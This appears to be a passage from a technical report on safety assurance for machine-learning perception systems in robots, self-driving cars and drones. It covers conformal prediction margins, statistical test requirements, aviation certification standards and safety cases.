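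### A margin from 99 past errors

*Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee without a model of human behaviour. Suppose engineers have forecast where each of 99 pedestrians would be two seconds later, measured the error of each forecast, and sorted the errors from smallest to largest. The car then meets another pedestrian.

If she comes from the same population as the others, her error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90 places, and so of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 past errors. If that past error is 1.4 metres, a circle of that radius around her forecast position has a 90% chance of containing her true position.

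In general, for $n$ past errors and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the radius is the $p$-th smallest error, where

$$p = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With $n = 99$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this gives $p = 90$. If $p$ comes out larger than $n$, there are too few errors to set any limit.

The guarantee holds for any forecasting network, though an inaccurate one produces large circles. Engineers must not use the 99 pedestrians to train the network, because its errors on people it has learned from would be misleadingly small. The method's full name is *split conformal prediction* because engineers split the data into one part for training and another for measuring errors.

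A planner needs to know where the pedestrian will be at many moments, not just one. Suppose it uses ten time steps and wants a 90% chance that she stays within all ten circles. The simplest method, called a *union bound*, adds up the failure probabilities. If each circle fails at most 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is at most 10%. But with $\delta = 0.01$,

$$p = \lceil 100 \times 0.99 \rceil = 99$$

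so the radius at every step is the largest of the 99 errors. With eleven steps, $p$ comes to 100, and the 99 errors are too few to set a limit at all.

The union bound is usually too cautious because failures tend to occur together. A forecast that is far off after three seconds is probably also far off after three and a half. Engineers can instead record the largest error on each pedestrian's whole path and use the 90th smallest of those values as the radius for every step, although it may be much too large for the early ones. Shu and colleagues model how errors at different steps are related, which can give tighter margins.

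By the same formula, a one-in-a-million guarantee needs about a million recorded errors, because $p$ is no larger than $n$ only if $n$ is at least 999,999. With ten steps and a union bound, the minimum is about ten million. With that minimum, the radius would be the largest error recorded, perhaps from someone who suddenly ran into the road. The circle might then not be much smaller than the reachable set.

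### Planning with the margin

Lindemann and colleagues built a planner that uses these circles. Suppose a car must stay at least 0.5 metres from a pedestrian, and the circle for a given moment has a radius of 1.4 metres. The planner keeps the car at least 1.9 metres from her forecast position. If her true position is inside the circle, she can be at most 1.4 metres closer to the car than forecast, which leaves at least the required 0.5 metres.

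The planner makes new forecasts at every step, plans several seconds ahead and carries out only the first step of the plan. The circles for the near future are small because forecasts are more accurate over short periods. In a simulation of a robot moving among three pedestrians, replanning reduced the route's average penalty, which was larger for high speeds, by 11% compared with following a single plan from the start.

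In the same simulation, 498 of 500 test runs (99.6%) stayed within every circle for 20 steps, although the planner was set for 95%. The difference is consistent with the union bound, which is known to be conservative.

The researchers also tested the planner in CARLA, a driving simulator, with four pedestrians at a junction. They used 1,500 simulated runs to set the circles and 100 to test the planner, and the car came too close to a pedestrian in one of the test runs. This result is consistent with the guarantee of at most 5% but barely enough to establish it, because a true rate of nearly 5% would still produce one violation or none in 100 runs about one time in twenty.

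The CARLA test also departed from the proof in several ways. Each run had 60 steps, but the researchers set the circles for only 30 because they had too few recorded runs. For each forecast length, they used the smallest radius they had found at any time during a run. They also let the planner break the distance rule, with a penalty, when it had no permitted plan, whereas the proof assumes that one always exists. In a dense crowd the circles may leave no room for a permitted plan, so the vehicle has to stop or give up the guarantee, which roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*.

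### Ninety per cent of whom?

Like calibration, a 90% guarantee is an average over everyone, so it can hold even if the circles usually fail for one group. Suppose that 95 of every 100 pedestrians carry on as before and 5 step into the road. The guarantee would still hold if the circles contained 90 of the 95 who carry on and none of the 5 who step out.

*SPARC* (Hossain, Teusch and Müller, 2026) forecasts how people move their bodies and ranks each forecast's uncertainty by how much the movement differs from the training data. The average error in the most uncertain tenth of cases was 1.79 times the overall average, so a single radius for everyone would be too small more often in that tenth. SPARC therefore widens its margins when the forecast is more uncertain, though its guarantee still holds only on average over all cases.

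Shu and colleagues calculate separate margins for different driving situations, such as junctions and roundabouts. Each situation then gets its own guarantee, but needs enough recorded errors of its own. This only works for groups that the car can identify in advance, so it can't provide a separate margin for people who are about to step out.

The guarantee also holds only on average across the sets of past errors that engineers might collect. With 99 errors, the true coverage of the circles varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky set could leave it at 85%. Engineers can reduce this variation by collecting more errors, or allow for it by choosing a larger radius.

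### When the margin changes what people do

Conformal prediction requires the next pedestrian to come from the same population as the recorded ones. Lindemann and colleagues therefore assume that the vehicle's actions don't change how people behave, which they consider approximately true when a car drives conservatively. But pedestrians watch approaching cars, and they may react differently to a car that adds a safety margin because it drives differently from the one that recorded the data.

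Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, studied this problem in simulation. Their repair is to repeat the measurement. Engineers calculate a margin, let the vehicle drive with it, record the new errors and calculate a new margin. To avoid large jumps, they move only part of the way from the old margin $q$ to the newly calculated one $\hat q$:

$$q_{\text{next}} = (1-\gamma)\,q + \gamma\,\hat{q}$$

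where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. They stop when the margin hardly changes any more.

The process settles if a change in the margin causes a smaller change in the next calculated margin. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and each new margin is 1 metre plus half the old one. Starting from zero, the margins are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 metres, approaching 2. If each new margin is instead 1 metre plus 1.2 times the old one, the margins are 1, 2.2, 3.6 and 5.4 metres, and they grow without limit.

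The table gives results for three simulated vehicles that all avoid each other using such margins. The target was for at most 10% of positions to fall outside their circles.

| Method | Positions outside the circles | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Margin calculated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Margin recalculated repeatedly | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
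| Margin recalculated and forecaster retrained | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

The margin that was calculated only once missed its target by a factor of four. It still prevented most collisions, because a vehicle can leave its circle without hitting anything. It probably missed because, once all three vehicles used margins, they strayed three to four times as far from their reference paths, so the forecasts and errors from the earlier runs no longer applied.

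When only one of two vehicles used a margin, the margin was instead much too large, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. Only 0.3% of positions fell outside the circles, compared with a target of 15%. Engineers therefore can't assume that a change in behaviour always makes the margin too small, or always too large.

Retraining the forecaster as well as recalculating the margin gave the best results in both experiments. Without retraining, the three-vehicle margins seemed to settle after four rounds but began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds.

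The repair would be harder to use with real pedestrians. Each round needs new recordings of people near a vehicle whose margin may still be wrong. The proof that the process settles also assumes that small changes in the margin cause only small changes in behaviour. But a pedestrian may wait for one car and cross in front of another that slows only slightly more. People could also change their behaviour over months, for example by stepping out more often once they learn that self-driving cars stop for them.

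Lindemann and colleagues suggest a margin that still holds if behaviour changes by a limited amount. For example, if the probability of any event changes by at most 5 percentage points, a margin calculated for 95% coverage still gives at least 90%. But someone has to set that limit before knowing how people will respond. A reachable set doesn't have this weakness, because a limit on walking speed holds whether or not the pedestrian reacts to the car.

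### Less than one dangerous failure in a million hours

Thumm and colleagues combined a conformal margin with a verified stop to protect a person working near a robot arm. They took their target from ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine control systems. Robots that work beside people commonly have to meet its *performance level d*, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

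Their system estimates the positions of 13 of the person's joints from camera images and forecasts them for the next 0.4 seconds. It puts a sphere around each forecast position, with a radius set by conformal prediction for 99.99% coverage. SARA shield then checks whether the arm can stop before it enters any space the person could occupy according to those spheres.

The researchers calculated the rate of dangerous failures as

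$$\text{failures per hour} = N \times P(F) \times P(D \mid F)$$

where $N$ is the number of safety checks per hour, $P(F)$ is the probability that at least one joint leaves its sphere, and $P(D \mid F)$ is the probability that this leads to a dangerous contact. The system makes 900,000 checks per hour, and they put $P(F)$ at 1.3%, which means thousands of failed forecasts every hour. The low final rate therefore depends on contact being extremely rare after a failed forecast.

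To estimate how rare dangerous contacts are, they replayed the failed forecasts in simulation with the person at random places around the arm. Only 4 of 265 billion placements ended in a dangerous contact. From this they calculated, with 99.999% confidence, that the rate is at most 9.5 per 10 million hours, just under the limit. The table compares this with other ways of setting the margin.

| Margin | Median volume of the spheres | Upper limit on dangerous failures per hour |
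|---|---|---|
| Worst-case movement at up to 2 m/s | 0.686 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, separate for each joint and time | 0.090 m³ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one setting for all joints and times | 0.413 m³ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The network's own estimate of its uncertainty | 0.011 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The conformal spheres were 7.6 times smaller than the worst-case ones, so the arm would have to stop less often. Calibration matters because with only the network's own estimate of its uncertainty, the limit is about one dangerous failure every 62 hours (last row).

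The result assumes that exactly one person is present and that she spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's path. If she spent 23 minutes there, the limit would rise roughly tenfold and exceed the permitted rate. The researchers also removed movements faster than 2 metres per second from the test data, so the result doesn't cover someone who lunges or trips.

The recordings came from only seven people. The researchers trained the system on five of them, set the margins using half of a sixth person's recordings, and tested it on the seventh. In the test, 0.016% of joint positions fell outside their spheres, compared with the intended 0.01%, so the margins didn't carry over perfectly from one person to the next. Billions of random placements make the estimate of contact more precise, but they don't add new ways of moving.

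Thumm and colleagues describe the result as "necessary but not sufficient" for performance level d, which also sets requirements for the design of the control system. Their control system has no backup hardware. When they ran it on a real robot arm, the arm stopped before the operator could reach it in every trial, but they don't report how many trials they ran.

The figure doesn't apply to a car either. The robot forecasts 0.4 seconds ahead, in which time a person moving at 2 metres per second covers 0.8 metres. The car in the earlier example needs 2.7 seconds to stop, which is long enough for a pedestrian to change her mind and reach the middle of the road.

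## What evidence do regulators accept?

Thumm and colleagues could compare their robot with a numerical limit set by a standard for machine controls. Aviation regulators also set numerical limits, but nobody can fly enough test hours to demonstrate the failure rates required for airliners. Regulators therefore ask for evidence of how engineers designed and built the software. Established standards describe that evidence in detail for ordinary software, but regulators and standards bodies were still writing the requirements for trained networks in late 2026.

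### Why a network doesn't fit the usual method

Before an aircraft design can enter service, a regulator has to *certify* it, which means formally accepting that it meets the safety rules. The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178. It requires engineers to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to lines of code (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, 2023).

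Suppose the system is required to warn the pilot if an intruder will pass within 500 feet. A reviewer can find the lines of code that calculate the passing distance and those that compare it with 500 feet, and check that both are correct. Engineers have to justify or remove any line that no requirement explains.

The code that runs a neural network could pass the same review, because it does only simple arithmetic and a reviewer can check each step. But the network's parameters determine whether that code detects aircraft or runways, and a reviewer can't match any of a detector's millions of parameters to a requirement such as "detect gliders". *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, likewise states that the training procedure produces the detailed design and that nobody can trace that design directly to what the system is supposed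 to do.

*Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) points to tasks that conventional engineering can't readily solve, such as perception in poor visibility. Regulators could avoid the problem by refusing to certify trained networks, but those tasks would then remain hard to solve.

Gariel and colleagues, of the aviation company Xwing, compare a camera with a radar. Engineers can use known physics to model each step of radar detection, from the outgoing pulse to the processed echo, and combine these models to analyze the whole sensor. This is impractical for a camera because too many unknown conditions affect the image. The alternative is to train a network on the complete task and measure its performance statistically.

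### Evidence about data and training

Gariel and colleagues note that if the network's parameters and software are fixed and its calculations are repeatable, its output depends on five things: the training code, the starting parameters, the training data, the code that runs the finished network, and the image it receives. An applicant can record the first four exactly. Xwing's engineers tracked every image and corrected label the way programmers track changes to code, so they could repeat the training and get an identical network, byte for byte.

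Repeatable training lets an investigator identify the images that produced a faulty detector, but it doesn't make the detector work well. To achieve that, the applicant first has to define the operational design domain by listing the conditions the aircraft may meet and how often it will meet them. The applicant then collects two sets of images that cover those conditions, one for developing the network and one for the final test. The two sets should at least come from different flights, and the test set should preferably come from an independent organisation.

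The test set loses its value if engineers keep using it to choose between versions. Suppose each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If engineers try 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, is taking a similar approach and calls this kind of evidence *learning assurance*. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a research project that the agency funded concentrated on whether the data are representative, whether the network will perform as well on new data as on its training data, and whether it is robust.

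### One requirement and its test

Suppose an applicant requires the system to be tracking an intruder by the time the intruder is 670 metres away, in at least 95% of encounters in which it is below the horizon and visibility is poor. The distance comes from the 100-foot climb discussed earlier.

The applicant needs recordings of encounters in those conditions that include the intruder's true position. By the same calculation as for ViSafe's flights, the applicant needs 59 encounters without a failure to establish the requirement with 95% confidence, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 5%. If there is one failure, the applicant needs 93 encounters in total.

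A test this small would also reject most detectors that meet the requirement. A detector with a true success rate of 97% would get through 59 encounters without a failure only about 17% of the time. An applicant whose detector is only slightly better than required needs a much larger test.

The applicant has to count encounters rather than images, and even a large dataset may contain too few. Amazon's dataset has roughly 5,000 flight sequences. Visibility is poor in 5% of the sequences, and 19% of the aircraft are below the horizon. If the two are unrelated, only about 48 sequences would combine poor visibility with an intruder below the horizon, which is too few for this one requirement even if engineers used none of them for training.

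Gariel and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. They trained a detector on 724 images from Xwing's flights and tested it on 379 others, where its average precision was 79%. When they divided the test images into four bands of distance up to 1,500 metres, the detector did better at short range, as they expected. They present this as a demonstration of the method, not as evidence for certifying the detector.

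Their labels may also omit some aircraft, which would matter in a real application. The software placed the first boxes using the intruders' ADS-B broadcasts and radar data, and people could then correct them. If an aircraft doesn't broadcast and the radar misses it, it may have no label unless a person notices it in the image. If the network also misses an unlabeled aircraft, the test can't count the miss, although the camera is there to find exactly this kind of aircraft.

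### What ASTM F3442 asks for

ASTM F3442, the industry standard behind the risk ratio of 0.30, also sets limits on tracking. The 2020 edition, as described by Ghosh and colleagues, covers drones up to 25 feet across that fly slower than 100 knots, and it doesn't prescribe a type of sensor. At the relevant intruder range, the system must have a probability of more than 95% of tracking the intruder and must estimate its distance to within 15%. The standard also limits the error in estimating how fast the intruder's direction is changing.

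Like overall recall, the 95% could include much weaker performance below the horizon. If 81% of intruders were on or above the horizon and 19% below it, about as in Amazon's dataset, a detector that tracked all of those on or above the horizon but only 75% of those below would still track about 95.3% overall.

The 15% limit on distance is hard to meet with a single camera, because a large aircraft far away can cover as many pixels as a small one nearby. When an intruder spans 14 pixels, an error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by only about 7%. But if the software mistakes ViSafe's 1.8-metre test drone for the 3.2-metre one, it overestimates the distance by 78%.

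Ghosh and colleagues concluded from flights with a light aircraft and a helicopter that AirTrack satisfied the standard out to a range of 700 metres. This is the developers' own assessment, not a regulator's approval. A drone and a light aircraft approaching each other at a combined 80 metres per second would cover 700 metres in less than nine seconds.

### Where the rules stood in late 2026

EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021 and extended it in March 2024. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works together with them. That would cover a camera that alerts a pilot to traffic, but apparently not a delivery drone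 that swerves without human input. The proposal is generic, and EASA planned a second one for 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

SAE International and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE at one point aimed to publish the standard in December 2025, and the August 2025 presentation gave a date of June 2026. In late October 2026, the EUROCAE working group's web page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

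The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The avoidance network of Dadkhah Tehrani and colleagues learns by trial and error, so only a later edition could cover it.

The draft also excludes the most critical functions. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, and engineers can't use the draft for anything above level C. Whether they can use it for the camera therefore depends on the camera's role. If the camera only helps a pilot who is also looking out of the window, a missed aircraft leaves her no worse off than having no camera, as long as she doesn't rely on it and look out less. If the camera is the only protection against a collision, a miss is far more serious, and the function may well rank above level C.

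The draft treats a network's safety as a matter of measured performance. The presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A detector that misses 5% of intruders can therefore be acceptable if the aircraft's designers allowed for that many misses. This approach is more realistic than requiring a faultless detector, but the result depends heavily on whether the test data represent real flights.

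In the United States, the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It describes how the agency plans to develop its methods and distinguishes networks that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service. It doesn't provide a ready-made procedure for certifying a detector. A company can still seek approval without a finished standard by agreeing with the regulator on what evidence to provide, but it has to justify each point itself.

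Part 108, the rule on drones flying beyond their pilots' sight, was not settled either. It would let qualified operators make such flights without applying for a waiver each time (CSIS, *Beyond Line of Sight*, 2026). On 3 December 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final text was still under federal review.

The final text could make cameras more or less important. When the FAA reopened the debate in early 2026, some commenters said the only workable solution was for crewed aircraft at low altitude to carry transmitters, perhaps cheap portable ones. A smaller group wanted drones to detect crewed aircraft themselves. If nearly every aircraft broadcast its position, a camera would be needed mainly when a transmitter failed or a pilot didn't comply.

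### Three billion hours

Regulators can't simply wait for test flights to settle the matter. If a system fails at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of no failures in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. This falls to 5% when

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ hours of testing without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about $3/n$ per hour. The table shows how quickly the required testing grows as the target rate falls.

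| Highest acceptable failure rate | Hours needed without a failure | Time with 1,000 aircraft flying non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342 years |

The last row applies to airliners. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that the rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the life of all aircraft of a type. Such a fleet may make up to a billion flights of about an hour and a half each, so the limit is about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Small drones don't necessarily have to meet the same limit.

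Self-driving cars are no easier to test. Road accidents in the United States kill a little over 10 people per billion miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars cause no more than one death per billion miles, a company would have to test them for 3 billion miles without a death and without significantly changing the software.

For ordinary aircraft software, knowledge of the design makes up for the shortage of failure-free hours. Suppose that reviewers are 95% confident that a program has no faults, and it then runs for $n$ hours without failing. The chance of a failure in the next $10n$ hours is less than 4%, whatever failure rate any faults would cause. Faults that cause frequent failures would almost certainly have shown up already, and faults that cause very rare ones probably won't cause a failure soon. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that without the prior confidence,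 the chance of getting through another $n$ hours without a failure is only about 50%.

They suggest using this result in stages. If the first few aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing could be enough to begin. Experience from that year then supports a larger fleet.

A neural detector can't use this shortcut directly, because nobody is 95% confident that it has no faults. AirTrack, for example, misses some aircraft, and its developers have measured how often. It still makes sense to introduce such a system gradually, but much more of the evidence for its safety has to come from its early flights.

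Testing is more manageable when the failure rate is split into how often dangerous encounters happen and how often the drone fails to avoid a collision in them. Suppose a drone meets a non-cooperative aircraft on a collision course once in 100,000 hours and fails to avoid it once in 1,000 such encounters. It collides once in 100 million hours. Demonstrating that rate in ordinary flight would take 300 million hours without a collision, but 3,000 staged encounters without a failure would establish the 1 in 1,000 rate. The calculation requires a reliable estimate of how often the encounters happen and staged encounters that are as difficult as real ones.

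### When a second sensor helps

Redundancy reduces the testing further if two sensors fail independently. If a camera and a radar each miss 1 intruder in 10,000, both would miss the same intruder in only 1 of 100 million encounters. Engineers could then test each sensor in about 30,000 encounters instead of testing the pair in 300 million.

A small overlap in the sensors' failures undoes most of this gain. If 1% of each sensor's failures have a cause that defeats both, the two sensors fail together about once in a million encounters, a hundred times as often as multiplying their failure rates would imply. For example, a small glider flying low over a forest might reflect little radar energy and also be hard to distinguish from the trees.

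Bloomfield and Rushby accept that systems with varied components are generally more reliable, but they see no feasible way to prove that the components fail independently. Ruling out a joint failure rate of 1 in 100 million by counting joint failures would take 300 million encounters, the same amount of testing that the independence argument was meant to avoid.

The way engineers collect data can also hide the overlap. If radar supplies the labels for the camera's test images, the test doesn't measure how well the camera detects aircraft that the radar misses, which are the ones the camera has to detect as the backup.

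Two sensors also don't help if their results pass through the same faulty software. Radar and lidar both detected Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, but the software discarded her past positions each time it reclassified her.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to trust the network as little as possible and to add a *guard*, a simpler system that can override the network and be verified by conventional methods. For example, a guard that uses ordinary satellite navigation can keep a drone inside a permitted block of airspace, whatever its networks do. If few other aircraft use that airspace, the drone needs its camera less often.

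A guard against collisions is harder to build because it has to locate the other aircraft or pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise safety layers such as responsibility-sensitive safety for using the same picture of the surroundings as the main system, so that a pedestrian missed by the detector is missing from both. They suggest giving the guard its own perception software with a simpler task. It wouldn't need to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian, and could put a generous safety margin around any object. That would have removed the problem of reclassifying Herzberg, although the guard would still have had to leave enough room for her to move.

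Simple guards cause false alarms, though. A car's main system may correctly identify an empty cardboard box ahead, while the guard detects only an obstacle and brakes hard. Small drones also have little capacity to carry a radar as a guard.

### Safety cases for cars

Companies that develop self-driving cars usually organise their evidence as a *safety case*, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence. The main claim might be that the car won't hit pedestrians more often than a stated rate. Smaller claims support it, for example that the detector finds pedestrians in time, that pedestrians rarely move outside the forecast area, and that the brakes work. Each claim needs support from test results or analysis. The company also has to explain why the people in the test data behave like those the car will meet.

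Several standards cover parts of this argument. ISO 21448 covers *safety of the intended functionality*, meaning hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Uber's software in Tempe, for example, followed its design when it assigned no goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. None of these standards can list everything people on a street might do.

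UL 4600 also requires companies to keep checking their claims in service, using *safety performance indicators*. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should stay at least a metre from pedestrians. Suppose a company claims in its safety case that its cars come closer than this at most once in 10,000 encounters, but the fleet records 50 cases in 100,000. The claim is then almost certainly wrong, and engineers can find this out before a car hits anyone. But if the cars measure the distance with their own detectors, the count will leave out any pedestrians the detectors missed.

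Governments check vehicles at different stages. In countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations, an authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts later through investigations and recalls.

One US rule that deals directly with detecting what is ahead requires automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. The rule concerns what the car does, so the manufacturer doesn't have to explain how a network recognises a pedestrian. Emergency braking could act as a guard for a self-driving car, but it covers only some kinds of collision. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing systems, built to a lower voluntary standard, were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against side-on collisions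 at junctions.
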